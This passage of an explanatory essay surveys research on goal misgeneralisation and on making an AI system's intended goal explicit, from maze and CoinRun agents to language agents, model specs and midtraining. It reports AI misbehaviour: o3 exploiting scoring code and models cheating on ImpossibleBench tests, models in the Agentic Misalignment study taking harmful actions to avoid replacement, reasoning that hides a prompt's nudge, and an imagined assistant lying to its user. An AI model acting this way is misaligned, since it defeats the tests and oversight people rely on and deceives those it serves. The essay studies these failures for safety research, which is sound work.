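The experiments with the dish show how much the threshold depends on inductive bias. In the main version, the agent's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers included each position only once, ordinary training worked fairly well even with few levels that distinguished the goals. Adding copies of the dish's position made the results significantly worse, although the reward and the mazes were the same.

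The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. The simpler method can collect only levels that the training mix produces. ACCEL, the more advanced method, also makes small random changes to the levels in its collection, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these changes could produce more distinguishing levels only from levels that were already distinguishing.

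In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure when 1% of training levels distinguished the goals, and some did so at lower shares. When researchers gave ACCEL the true regret, it was robust in all three tasks, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels distinguished the goals. To calculate the true regret, they had to work out the best achievable score for every level. With three keys and ten chests, that meant comparing 21,600 orders of collection, so designers could not expect to do the same for a complicated real task.

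The more practical estimate takes the best score the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. This worked in the two cheese tasks but failed badly with keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests within reach and the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one each time, its estimated regret is 0, although it misses two chests. The adversary then discards a level the agent would have learned from. The agent rarely got high scores by luck in the distinguishing levels because they had few chests. The error affected ACCEL more because it has greater freedom to change levels, and with this estimate it did worse than ordinary training.

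Training for longer is a possible alternative, since it should reduce the tolerance ε. In the task with the dish, ordinary training at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped producing misgeneralisation when it ran for longer than the standard 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. However, regret-based methods take longer to run because they have to try out extra levels. In the two cheese tasks, they took about twice as long for the same amount of training.

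An adversary can search only the situations that its designers have made possible. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods had none to collect, so ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create some by moving the cheese or altering the numbers of keys and chests.

### The reward still has to be right

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their approach assumes that designers can train the agent in situations that separate the goals once they have identified those situations, and that the reward favours the intended goal there. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

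The shop's refund assistant shows why both assumptions matter. Suppose it earns 3 points if a customer is satisfied and 0 if not. Customers who insist on a refund are satisfied only if they get one, but the shop wants to refund only faulty goods. The developers can add insistent customers whose goods aren't faulty to the training, deduct 4 points for each refund of goods that aren't faulty, or do both.

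| Reward | Insistent customers all have faulty goods | Some insistent customers have sound goods |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction only | "Refund if faulty" and "refund if they insist" score the same | Refunding sound goods scores 3, refusing scores 0 |
| Satisfaction, minus 4 for refunding sound goods | The two goals still score the same | Refunding sound goods scores −1, refusing scores 0 |

Like the clause about the coin, the deduction alone changes nothing. Adding the customers alone makes matters worse, because the scores then favour giving in to anyone who insists, whereas before they favoured neither goal. Training favours the shop's policy only if the developers do both. The deduction must also be large enough that refunding sound goods scores less than refusing. If it were 1 point, refunding them would still score 2 and refusing would score 0.

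A more explicit reward therefore helps in situations the agent encounters during training, and adding more situations helps if the reward is correct in them. Regret-based training makes a correct reward more important, because it concentrates on situations that may be rare in the original mix. Designers are less likely to have considered these situations when they wrote the reward, and if the reward is wrong there, the method will train the agent more heavily on the mistake.

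### Features that nobody thinks to vary

Shah and colleagues imagine a conversation between Alice and her scheduling assistant, which learned to book restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual restaurant. When she says she doesn't want to get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

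The absence of a pandemic was one of several features that stayed fixed throughout the assistant's training. Shah and colleagues also mention the absence of a major world war, cheap clean water in developed countries, and quantum computers not having replaced ordinary ones. A designer who listed thirty such features could probably vary many of them, at least in simulation. The harder problem is the features that nobody has thought to list.

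People miss relevant features even in much simpler tasks. Shah and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another system detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and was more likely to predict the disease in images from hospitals with sicker patients. If the designers had known to look for these features, they could have collected images that separated the disease from the ruler or the hospital.

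Minimax regret does not remove this limit. Its guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can choose, and a scheduling simulator built in 2018 would probably not have included lockdowns. Even if it had, the designers would have needed to know what Alice would want during a lockdown, and they could not have learned that from her earlier choices. Developers of language models can describe a pandemic to the system in a sentence, which is far less work than building a simulator, but someone still has to think of the pandemic and decide on the right response.

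### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If designers can't anticipate every situation, they might train a system to recognise an unfamiliar one and ask what to do. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a human when their outputs differ. They warn that a system that acts only when all the outputs match may be too cautious to be useful. The system may also fail to ask for help when it should, because models with the same inductive bias may all choose running to the wall.

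Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested letting an agent ask a supervisor for help in CoinRun. They trained the agent with the coin always at the right, then put it in levels with the coin elsewhere. The supervisor was a second agent that had trained on such levels, and it chose the first agent's next action whenever asked. They compared methods for deciding when to ask by how often the agent reached the coin at a given rate of asking, and ran each method on 1,000 levels.

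At first, the agent was set to ask for help when it was unsure what to do, using five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. All five improved on never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the rest. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, when help would have been most useful. An agent that has learned to run right can be quite certain that it should keep running.

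Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a separate model that flags inputs unlike those seen in training. This did better, particularly when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. But it did no better than having the agent ask for help at random moments, which clearly beat all five measures of uncertainty. They suspect that random requests help because they are spread through the level, so the supervisor can step in before the agent has passed the coin.

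To see how much better the agent could do, they trained two further policies on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask for help. Both did far better than asking at random. The first took the screen as input, and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal representation as input. It asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of the time) than when it was present (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide how to jump. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy for a policy that could not locate the coin.

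Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably does not represent the coin at all. This is plausible, because the agent could do well in training without noticing the coin. But the evidence is indirect, and the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained reached moved coins slightly more often than chance would explain. If the conclusion is right, an agent can't use its own uncertainty to detect a change in something it has learned to ignore. This may be less of a problem for a system that has learned about many more features of the world before its main training.

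The experiment did not account for the supervisor's time and assumed the supervisor knew the right action. Asking for help still has an advantage over varied training because the designers don't have to generate the new situations beforehand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention it as an alternative when no level available before deployment separates the goals.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent called ACE that first trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, then kept learning in the test levels without any reward information. The paper reports that ACE generalised the goal correctly. This approach reduces the need for a correct reward in new situations, but the agent still has to experience those situations.

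### Using a language model to suggest what might go wrong

Designers who can't predict which feature will matter might use a language model to identify it. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this with the maze game in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They paused an agent's training two-thirds of the way through, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and samples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the set-up might fail to teach a goal that would generalise. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the set-up did not distinguish the cheese from its location, and it suggested moving the cheese.

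This result is promising for such a simple task, but the prompt directed GPT-4 Turbo to look for this kind of failure, and the maze experiment was already well known, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of it. The model also suggested other possible flaws, which the researchers did not pursue. For a real system, someone would have to decide which of many suggestions were worth acting on.

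Nait El Barj and Sautory considered the case where designers can't train the agent on the new mazes, because they can't change the training environment or have no reward for the new situations. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places to collect examples of its behaviour, but didn't train it there. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of these attempts. It tended to favour whichever attempt came second, so they had it judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

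They repeated this for several sizes of the region in which the cheese could lie during training. The new reward model improved the agent's results on fully random mazes at seven sizes and matched the original reward at three others. The improvement was largest at size 4, where the cheese's position sometimes separated the two goals but the agent still had a strong habit of going to the corner. At size 1, the new reward model made no difference because the cheese was always in the corner, so the penalty for going there when the cheese was elsewhere never applied.

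## Stating the intent in the system's instructions

An instruction in a system's input has an advantage over a reward clause because it is still there after training ends. The penalty for finishing a level without the coin could not affect an agent that trained only on levels with the coin at the wall. An instruction such as "get the coin, wherever it is" could change what the agent does in the first level where the coin is somewhere else, but only if the agent has learned what the instruction means and has learned to follow it.

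### Agents with written goals

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents with written goals largely avoid both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Their language agents combine a language model with an ordinary program. The program stores the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations as sentences in files, and passes them to the model when the agent has to make a decision.

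Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory. The program records what the resident observes and prompts the model to identify which memories are important and, from time to time, to draw general conclusions from them. The model then writes a plan for the next day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading people to vote for him.

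The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers give a language agent its goal as a sentence, so they don't need a mathematical function that might reward the wrong thing.
2. The language model understands that sentence in new situations as well as familiar ones.
3. The agent acts on plans that the model writes to achieve the goal as the model understands it.
4. So the agent pursues the intended goal in new situations.

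An agent with the goal of putting the red brick on the blue one would not flip the red brick over, because the model does not classify that as stacking. An agent with the goal of winning the race would have no reason to circle in the lagoon. In the game with keys and chests, an agent given the intended goal would collect only as many keys as it needed. Designers could also settle the choice between the yellow gem and the red line by telling the agent whether colour or shape matters, even if the two had always appeared together before.

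Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to illustrate how much this might matter. He multiplied the probabilities of four claims, each conditional on the ones before it and on the arrival of artificial general intelligence. They reduce three of his probabilities, first by a lot and then by less.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
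| Systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than others | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems will meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This will permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 0.1 | about 0.0005 | about 0.019 |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make clear that the sizes of the reductions are assumptions. The table's figures also depend on the argument succeeding. Someone who gives the argument an even chance of being right, and otherwise accepts Carlsmith's figure, should average 0.0005 and 0.1, which gives about 0.05. Even the large reduction therefore only halves the estimated risk, so most of the disagreement is about whether the premises are true.

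One critic, Inchul Yum, accepts that language agents are easier to align but argues that this makes them more dangerous, because malicious people can also control them more easily. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that the relevant comparison is with a world where AI research continues without the strategy. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would be likely in that world too, and he omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This dispute is about misuse and doesn't test any of the three premises.

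### The model behind the sentence still had a reward

A language agent's goal may be a sentence, but the model that reads it has usually been trained with rewards. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay objected that tuning with human feedback scores a model on fairly long tasks. The model could learn policies from this that generalise badly, which would reintroduce goal misgeneralisation through its weights.

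Kirk-Giannini answered that a model would have to do three difficult things to misuse the agent it is part of: work out from isolated prompts that it was running an agent, form a plan to steer that agent, and store the plan where the model could find it again but people could not. The weights do not change while the agent runs, so the only place to store a plan is the agent's memory, which people can read.

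This reasonably answers a worry about secret plots, but goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a plot. Suppose the shop's refund assistant learned in training to give in to customers who insist. It could bring that habit to every conversation without knowing that it was part of an agent, and it would have nothing to hide in its memory.

The commenter also expected developers to train models specifically to act as agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model tuned this way and left to act on its own is not a language agent in the essay's sense, and that the essay claims only that some ways of building agents are safer. The commenter accepted much of this but doubted that developers would choose the safer design if a less safe one worked better. The commenter has been right about this so far, since developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks. The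 essay's argument therefore applies less directly to current agents than to the residents of Smallville.

A written goal can also lead to something like specification gaming without further training. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* describes "in-context reward hacking", in which an agent's outputs change the world, the results come back as new input, and the loop starts to optimise something. For example, an agent that has to get more replies to a company's posts might see that its rudest post got the most replies and write another rude one. The number of replies then works like a faulty reward function, even though nobody wrote one.

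The sentence may also leave things out. "Win the race" contains no rule against ramming other boats, so the agent has to supply one, as the worker who walked round the vase did. *Integrating Natural Language in Sequential Decision Problems* warns that ambiguous instructions lead agents to inconsistent interpretations and invalid decisions. The problem grows with longer tasks, because the agent has to interpret the sentence many times. Henderson (2025), in *Building Better Rules and Finding Shallow Alignment in AI Agents*, proposes checking written rules for ambiguities before agents use them, much as programmers use tools to find likely mistakes in code. This would help with ambiguous wording, but probably less with situations nobody has thought of.

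### Learning what an instruction means

Starace's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), proposes giving agents instructions in ordinary language to prevent goal misgeneralisation. The policy becomes π(a | s, Z), where Z is an encoding of the instruction, so the agent's next action a depends on the instruction as well as the situation s. These agents start from random weights, so they have to learn what the instructions mean during training.

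Starace's reasoning uses entropy, a measure of how much information a message carries on average. If a designer might want any of eight equally likely tasks, it takes 3 bits to identify one. A different sentence for each task can carry all 3 bits. If four of the tasks share one set of rewards and the other four share another, the rewards carry only 1 bit and leave four tasks to choose from. Starace hypothesises, without claiming strong confidence, that rewards typically lose more of the designer's meaning than sentences do for the same engineering effort.

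The hypothesis is that information about the intent is lost when it is expressed as a reward. In the coin game, however, the reward function identified the coin exactly, and the information was lost when the agent learned from that function. Information in a sentence can be lost in the same way, for example if an agent that knows no English trains with an instruction at the top of the screen.

| Training | What "get the coin" could come to mean |
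|---|---|
| Always "get the coin", with the coin at the right-hand wall | Nothing, because the sentence never changes |
| Also "get the gem", with the gem always at the left-hand wall | "Go right", as opposed to "go left" |
| Both instructions, with the objects in random places | "Go to the coin" |

The sentence is the same in every row, and the agent learns its intended meaning only from training situations where the object is away from its usual place. Language might still reduce the number of such situations the agent needs. If the agent trains on "get the gem" and "get the key" with those objects in random places, it may learn that "get the" means going to whatever object is named next. It could then apply this to the coin even if the coin never moved in training. A reward for a single task cannot draw on variety in other tasks this way.

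In the demonstrations that accompany Starace's code, agents carry out instructions such as "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". This shows that an agent can follow an instruction. Showing that instructions prevent misgeneralisation would require comparing agents with and without instructions on tasks where pursuing a proxy and following the instruction lead to different actions.

Good performance with instructions can also be misleading. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, found that models that control a robot from images and text still performed well after extreme changes to the instruction. This may partly reflect a useful tolerance of odd phrasing. But a model that performs equally well when the instruction makes little sense may be inferring the task from the image. If so, a more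 explicit instruction would make little difference.

Pretrained language models start from a better position. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay gave GPT-4 the keys-and-chests problem, explaining that any key opens any chest but works only once. GPT-4 described taking only as many keys as there were chests, which supports the claim about understanding. However, it only had to describe a plan, not carry it out, and it had never been rewarded for collecting keys.

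Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a case for which human text offers little guidance. A language agent running a mining submersible on the seabed, out of contact with people, discovers an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They think the agent could reason about the creatures under a description like "new lifeform", but accept that it might carry on mining, and that this could count as goal misgeneralisation. Their defence is that a human in charge might do the same. That comparison is fair if the alternative is a human operator, but in making it they concede that understanding the words of an instruction isn't always enough to know what its author would want.

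### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, in a case where an instruction and a set of examples suggested different behaviour. The model had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. The prompt contained an instruction to give the answer once the model knew the value of every variable, along with ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns.

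The researchers then gave Gopher sums with zero to three unknowns. It should have asked one question per unknown and then answered. It generalised correctly to sums with one and three unknowns, but with none it tended to ask a redundant question first. For example, when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and it gave the answer 8 only after the user typed 6.

In all ten examples, the model's first reply was a question, so the examples fitted "ask something, then answer" as well as they fitted the intended rule. The weights did not change, so the examples in the prompt were the only training for this task. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the research, uses the test to show that the failure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

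The test is relevant here because the written instruction should have settled which goal was intended. If a sum has no variables, none of its variables is unknown, and Gopher should answer at once. But a reader could also take the instruction to assume that the sum will have variables. "If there are no unknowns, answer immediately" would have been more explicit, and comparing the two wordings would have shown whether Gopher missed the implication or followed the examples regardless.

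Gopher predates InstructGPT and was trained only to predict the next word. Models with extensive training in following instructions would very probably answer 8 straight away, so the test is mainly of historical interest. It still clearly shows a pattern in the examples overriding a sentence in the model's input.

### From understanding to acting

A language agent also has to act on what the model understands, and the program around the model can't guarantee that it will. A commenter imagined an agent whose program stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that anybody who knows how the program works can still translate what it stores. That is true of the program, because people can read its code, but not of the model's weights, which determine what plan follows from the stored sentence.

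Another commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay argued that a language model does something like simulating a person. The simulated person would have goals that no file states, for much the same reasons that people do. Reading the file would then reveal only the stated goal.

The written plan may also omit what produced it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 argued for an answer that the prompt had nudged them towards, without mentioning the nudge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not greatly worried, partly because they thought nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt and partly because GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried it. The first reason is weaker now, because agents read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, and any of these may contain a nudge.

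They also suggest safeguards that don't depend on the model having the right goals. A second model could grade each plan for danger and block the ones that fail, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. Grading is more useful against misgeneralisation, because ten copies of one model share whatever tendencies its training produced.

The most direct way to test whether a system that understands the intent will act on it is to run the same task with and without a sentence stating that intent. METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes raised its score on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code. In some tasks it still did this when the researchers told it not to. When they asked o3 whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, its answer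 was no.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, makes this kind of failure easier to measure. The researchers altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. A model can pass such a test only by violating the description, so its pass rate is its rate of cheating. Stricter prompts, which told the model to stop and report a faulty test, greatly reduced cheating by some models. The looser prompts had left more room to interpret passing the tests as the user's goal.

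In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. The model found out that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in its instructions. The researchers made serious misconduct look like the only way to prevent this. Many models engaged in it, often after writing that it was unethical. When the researchers added direct prohibitions of that conduct to the instructions, it became less common but was far from eliminated. Later training has lowered the rate in newer models, but the experiment remains a strong test of written rules, because the rule was specific and was in the model's instructions.

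Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 80 of 100 runs without a prohibition and in 20 of 100 with one. The drop shows that adding the prohibition affected behaviour, but not that the model accepted the reason for the rule, since a prohibition may also make the situation look like a test. A third set of runs, with an unrelated sentence of similar length instead of the prohibition, would show how much of the drop comes from changing the prompt at all.

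### Why an instruction fails

In the 20 remaining runs, the model may not have understood that the rule applied. It may have understood this, but a habit or another goal outweighed the rule. Or it may have found a reading of the rule that permitted what it did. Researchers can look for differences between these causes in several ways.

| Check | Not understood | Outweighed | Reinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
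| Ask the model separately whether the act breaks the rule | It wrongly says no | It says yes | It says no, or claims an exception |
| Put the same rule in plainer words | Failures fall | Little change | Little change, unless the new wording removes the exception |
| Remove the competing goal or make the honest route easier | Little change | Failures fall | Failures may fall, as there is less need for an exception |
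| Rule out the exception by name | Little change | Little change | Failures fall, unless the model finds another |

No single check is decisive, but several that agree would be much better evidence than one. A model may judge a case correctly when asked about it but fail to notice it in the middle of a long task. Its written reasoning helps explain its behaviour but may leave out the real cause.

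o3's answers suggest that it understood the instruction but something outweighed it. The same goes for the models that called their own conduct unethical. The cheating in *ImpossibleBench* is harder to interpret, because the prompt gave the model two conflicting sources of information about what the user wanted, and a model might sincerely have read the tests as the better guide. Gopher may have asked its redundant question because it didn't understand the instruction or because the examples outweighed it.

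A failure to understand an instruction can count as goal misgeneralisation if a plainer sentence fixes the problem. The definition requires the system to be capable of the intended task, and Shah and colleagues include changing the prompt among the kinds of quick tuning that show a model to be capable.

The definition also requires correct feedback in training. Gopher meets this condition for the arithmetic task, because all ten examples were right. It is much less clear whether o3 does. If its training rewarded programs that passed tests by exploiting them, the reward was wrong and o3 learned what was rewarded. If the training rewarded only honest solutions and o3 generalised from them to passing tests by any means, that would be goal misgeneralisation. Both could produce the same behaviour, and only someone with access to the training rewards could tell which had happened. In the test by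 Lynch and colleagues, the model may also have pursued the goal in its instructions too single-mindedly, in which case part of the fault lies in how the researchers chose to word that goal.

Suppose a developer finds in testing that an agent sometimes acts outside its authorised scope. The agent may have misjudged where its authority ended, given finishing the task more weight than the limit, or read the limit as allowing an exception. If the agent could state the limit correctly in the same runs where it crossed it, stating it more clearly in the instructions would probably not help much. The developer would then need to find out whether training had ever rewarded the agent for crossing such limits, or had never included a task where staying within them made the task harder to finish.

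## Training on the text of a specification and its reasons

An instruction in the prompt works only while it is there, and a model that can state a rule may still not follow it. Developers can also train a model on text, which changes its weights. In the coin game, a clause that changed no training score could not change what the agent learned, because the agent was assumed to receive only scores. If a learner also has to predict text about its task, two goals that earn the same reward may no longer fit its training equally well.

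### Agents that learned to explain

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) showed this with game-playing agents. Each agent entered a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In one experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn full reward by following any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to follow.

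Agents trained on reward alone tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature. Other groups of agents also had to produce sentences explaining the objects and their choices, and each group's explanations mentioned only one feature, such as shape. In the test, these agents chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time, although every group had trained on the same rewards.

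The effect comes from the way the network shares its parts. One set of layers processes the image and remembers earlier ones, and separate outputs then choose a move and write the explanation. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + explanation loss

The first loss term is the same whether the agent follows colour or shape. But a network that also has to write about shape gets a lower second term if its shared layers represent shape clearly. The output that chooses moves can then use shape easily too. The sentences seem to work by changing the learner's inductive bias, since none of them is an instruction to choose by shape.

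The agents didn't need the explanations after training. Training them to predict the explanations worked better than giving them the explanations as input, the way an instruction is given. Explanations helped even when the reward already determined the right answer. In a 3D version of the ordinary task, agents trained with explanations succeeded over 90% of the time, while agents trained without them stayed close to chance.

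However, a program generated these explanations, and they were always correct. Explanations that responded to what the agent had just done also helped more than descriptions that ignored its behaviour. A designer who wrote "shape matters" once in a document could not count on the same effect.

### One principle or many

Constitutional AI instead gives the written principles to a judge model, and the learner receives only a score. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how detailed those principles need to be.

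The researchers began with five traits that an assistant might express: desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and a tendency to seek risks. They wrote four principles against each trait. They then gave a language model a question, two possible answers and one of the principles, and it estimated the probability that each answer was better. They trained a preference model, which scores answers, to reproduce these judgements. For comparison, they trained another using only general guidance to do what is best for humanity.

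With models of 175 billion parameters, the general guidance worked almost as well against the five traits as the principles written for them. It also produced a preference model that detected ordinary harmful content better than one trained on human feedback. When the general preference model supplied the reward for training an assistant, crowdworkers judged the assistant almost as harmless as one trained with principles aimed at specific harms. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

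A short specification can work well, but only because the judge supplies what the specification leaves out. Caputo points out that the judge takes its idea of "good for humanity" from its training data. It may favour perspectives that are common there, which would be hard to notice before deployment. Kundu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a shorter constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. The tests also measured what models said about power and survival, mostly in answer to multiple-choice questions, rather than what they did when they had a chance to act.

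### Reading the specification before the examples

A model spec, which some developers call a constitution, is a document in ordinary language that sets out how a language model should behave. Developers usually teach it by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such conversations are often consistent with several different values, and that the model needs to learn the intended one from another source.

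The method adds a stage, called midtraining, between pretraining and fine-tuning. A language model first writes many varied documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. The model being trained learns to predict the words of these documents, as it did with ordinary text in pretraining. After that, it trains on conversations that show the behaviour.

In the team's main illustration, developers want a model to value affordable things, but the only examples they have are conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and expresses similar tastes. These tastes could reflect a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or no wider value at all. The team wrote one spec that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model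 from Meta, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

The copies generalised differently. The first more often preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second more often endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

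A rule from probability theory shows why text can settle a tie like this:

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under one value ÷ probability under the other)

Suppose training on the first spec makes the model nine times as likely to learn affordability as patriotism (the number is invented). The cheese conversations are equally probable under both values, so they multiply the odds by 1 and leave them at 9 to 1. Training a neural network isn't literally this calculation, but the comparison is useful because the documents change where fine-tuning starts, and ambiguous examples don't reverse that change.

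Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models. They wanted to separate two effects. Documents in praise of American things might make a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next, or they might change what it learns from the cheese. To isolate the second effect, they calculated:

score with both − score with cheese only − score with documents only + score with neither

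If the four scores were a hypothetical 0.65, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, the result would be zero, because the documents and the cheese would each raise the score without changing the other's effect. If the score with both were 0.80 and the others stayed the same, the result would be 0.15.

Across six models and two values, the effect was clearly above zero in six cases, marginally so in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model showed the largest effect for American values and none for affordability. The replication isn't exact, because Baines and colleagues did not have all the original data or scoring code and trained each model once, whereas Li and colleagues used four runs. It still suggests that training on the documents often shifts a model's values directly, but has only a small and unreliable effect on what models of this size learn from later examples.

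### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues also tried the method on the agentic misalignment test, in which a model in charge of a company's email learns that the company may replace it. The spec they wrote for this test covers self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist writing on impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced.

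Each fine-tuning conversation had a single question and answer. None involved email, tools or a long task, so the test was very different in form from the training.

The main comparison was with deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. In its first stage, developers put the relevant part of the spec in a model's prompt, and the model reasons in writing about how the spec applies to a request before answering. The developers then delete the spec from the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the same reasoning and answer. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a judge that can read the spec. The baseline in this experiment used only the first stage. The table gives the share of runs in which two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models took harmful actions.

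| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning (deliberative-alignment baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then the same kind of conversations | 5% | 7% |

The baseline already trains on reasoning about the spec, so the last row shows the added effect of training on text about it. This text accounted for most of the improvement in Qwen2.5, while the conversations alone produced most of it in Qwen3.

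This result is better supported than the cheese result. When Baines and colleagues ran the same test on the released models, they measured 3% and 11% with the documents, compared with 48% and 14% without them.

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed around 40 times as many conversations to do equally well, and Qwen3 needed 10 times as many if the conversations included reasoning. But with 80,000 conversations, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents. Either enough reasoning examples can replace the documents, or the test had become too easy to show a remaining difference.

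A reader of *Model Spec Midtraining* argued that the order of training matters. A model that reads the spec before it has any concept of itself may learn that it is the kind of system the spec describes, whereas one that already knows it is an AI in training might learn to show its developers what they want to see. One of the researchers replied that the method normally comes before the model learns its identity, but that they had used finished chat models for the email test to find out whether the method would work on production systems. The low rates in the table therefore come from models trained in the order that worried the reader, and the test can't distinguish a model that accepts the spec from one that has learned to display it.

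### Rules, subrules and reasons

Researchers can use the same method to compare different ways of writing a spec. Some people expect reasons to generalise better than rules, because a model that has learned why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't cover. Others expect rules to generalise better, because more rules cover more situations and leave less room for interpretation, while values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation. According to Li and colleagues, this disagreement explains some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and people have so far argued it mostly on philosophical grounds.

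The researchers wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated each rule and the behaviour it required. The second broke each rule into many subrules. The third kept the five rules and explained the values and motives behind each. The second and third specs were equally long, so length could not explain any difference in their effects. The team trained the Qwen models on documents about each spec and then on conversations that followed it, using the same amount of text for every spec.

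Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. The researchers also examined how the models justified those actions in their reasoning. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies as grounds for doing harm, which the researchers call policy misuse. Both longer specs made this less common, but the one with reasons reduced it more.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
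|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| The same rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| The same rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is the most direct evidence on whether a more explicit specification helps, and it suggests that the benefit depends on what the specification makes explicit. A subrule excludes one misreading of a rule, but the reason for the rule can count against misreadings that nobody listed.

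Suppose, for example, that a customer with a perfectly good kettle claims a refund under the shop's policy, arguing that the service was faulty because he had to queue for half an hour.

| Version of the policy | Does it exclude the customer's argument? |
|---|---|
| "Refund only faulty goods." | Not clearly, if the assistant accepts that service is part of what he bought |
| The same rule, plus "Do not refund because a customer repeats the request" and "Do not refund because a customer threatens a bad review" | Only if somebody thought to add a subrule about queues |
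| The same rule, plus "A refund makes up for a product that does not work, and nothing else about the visit shows whether it works" | Yes, although it never mentions queues |

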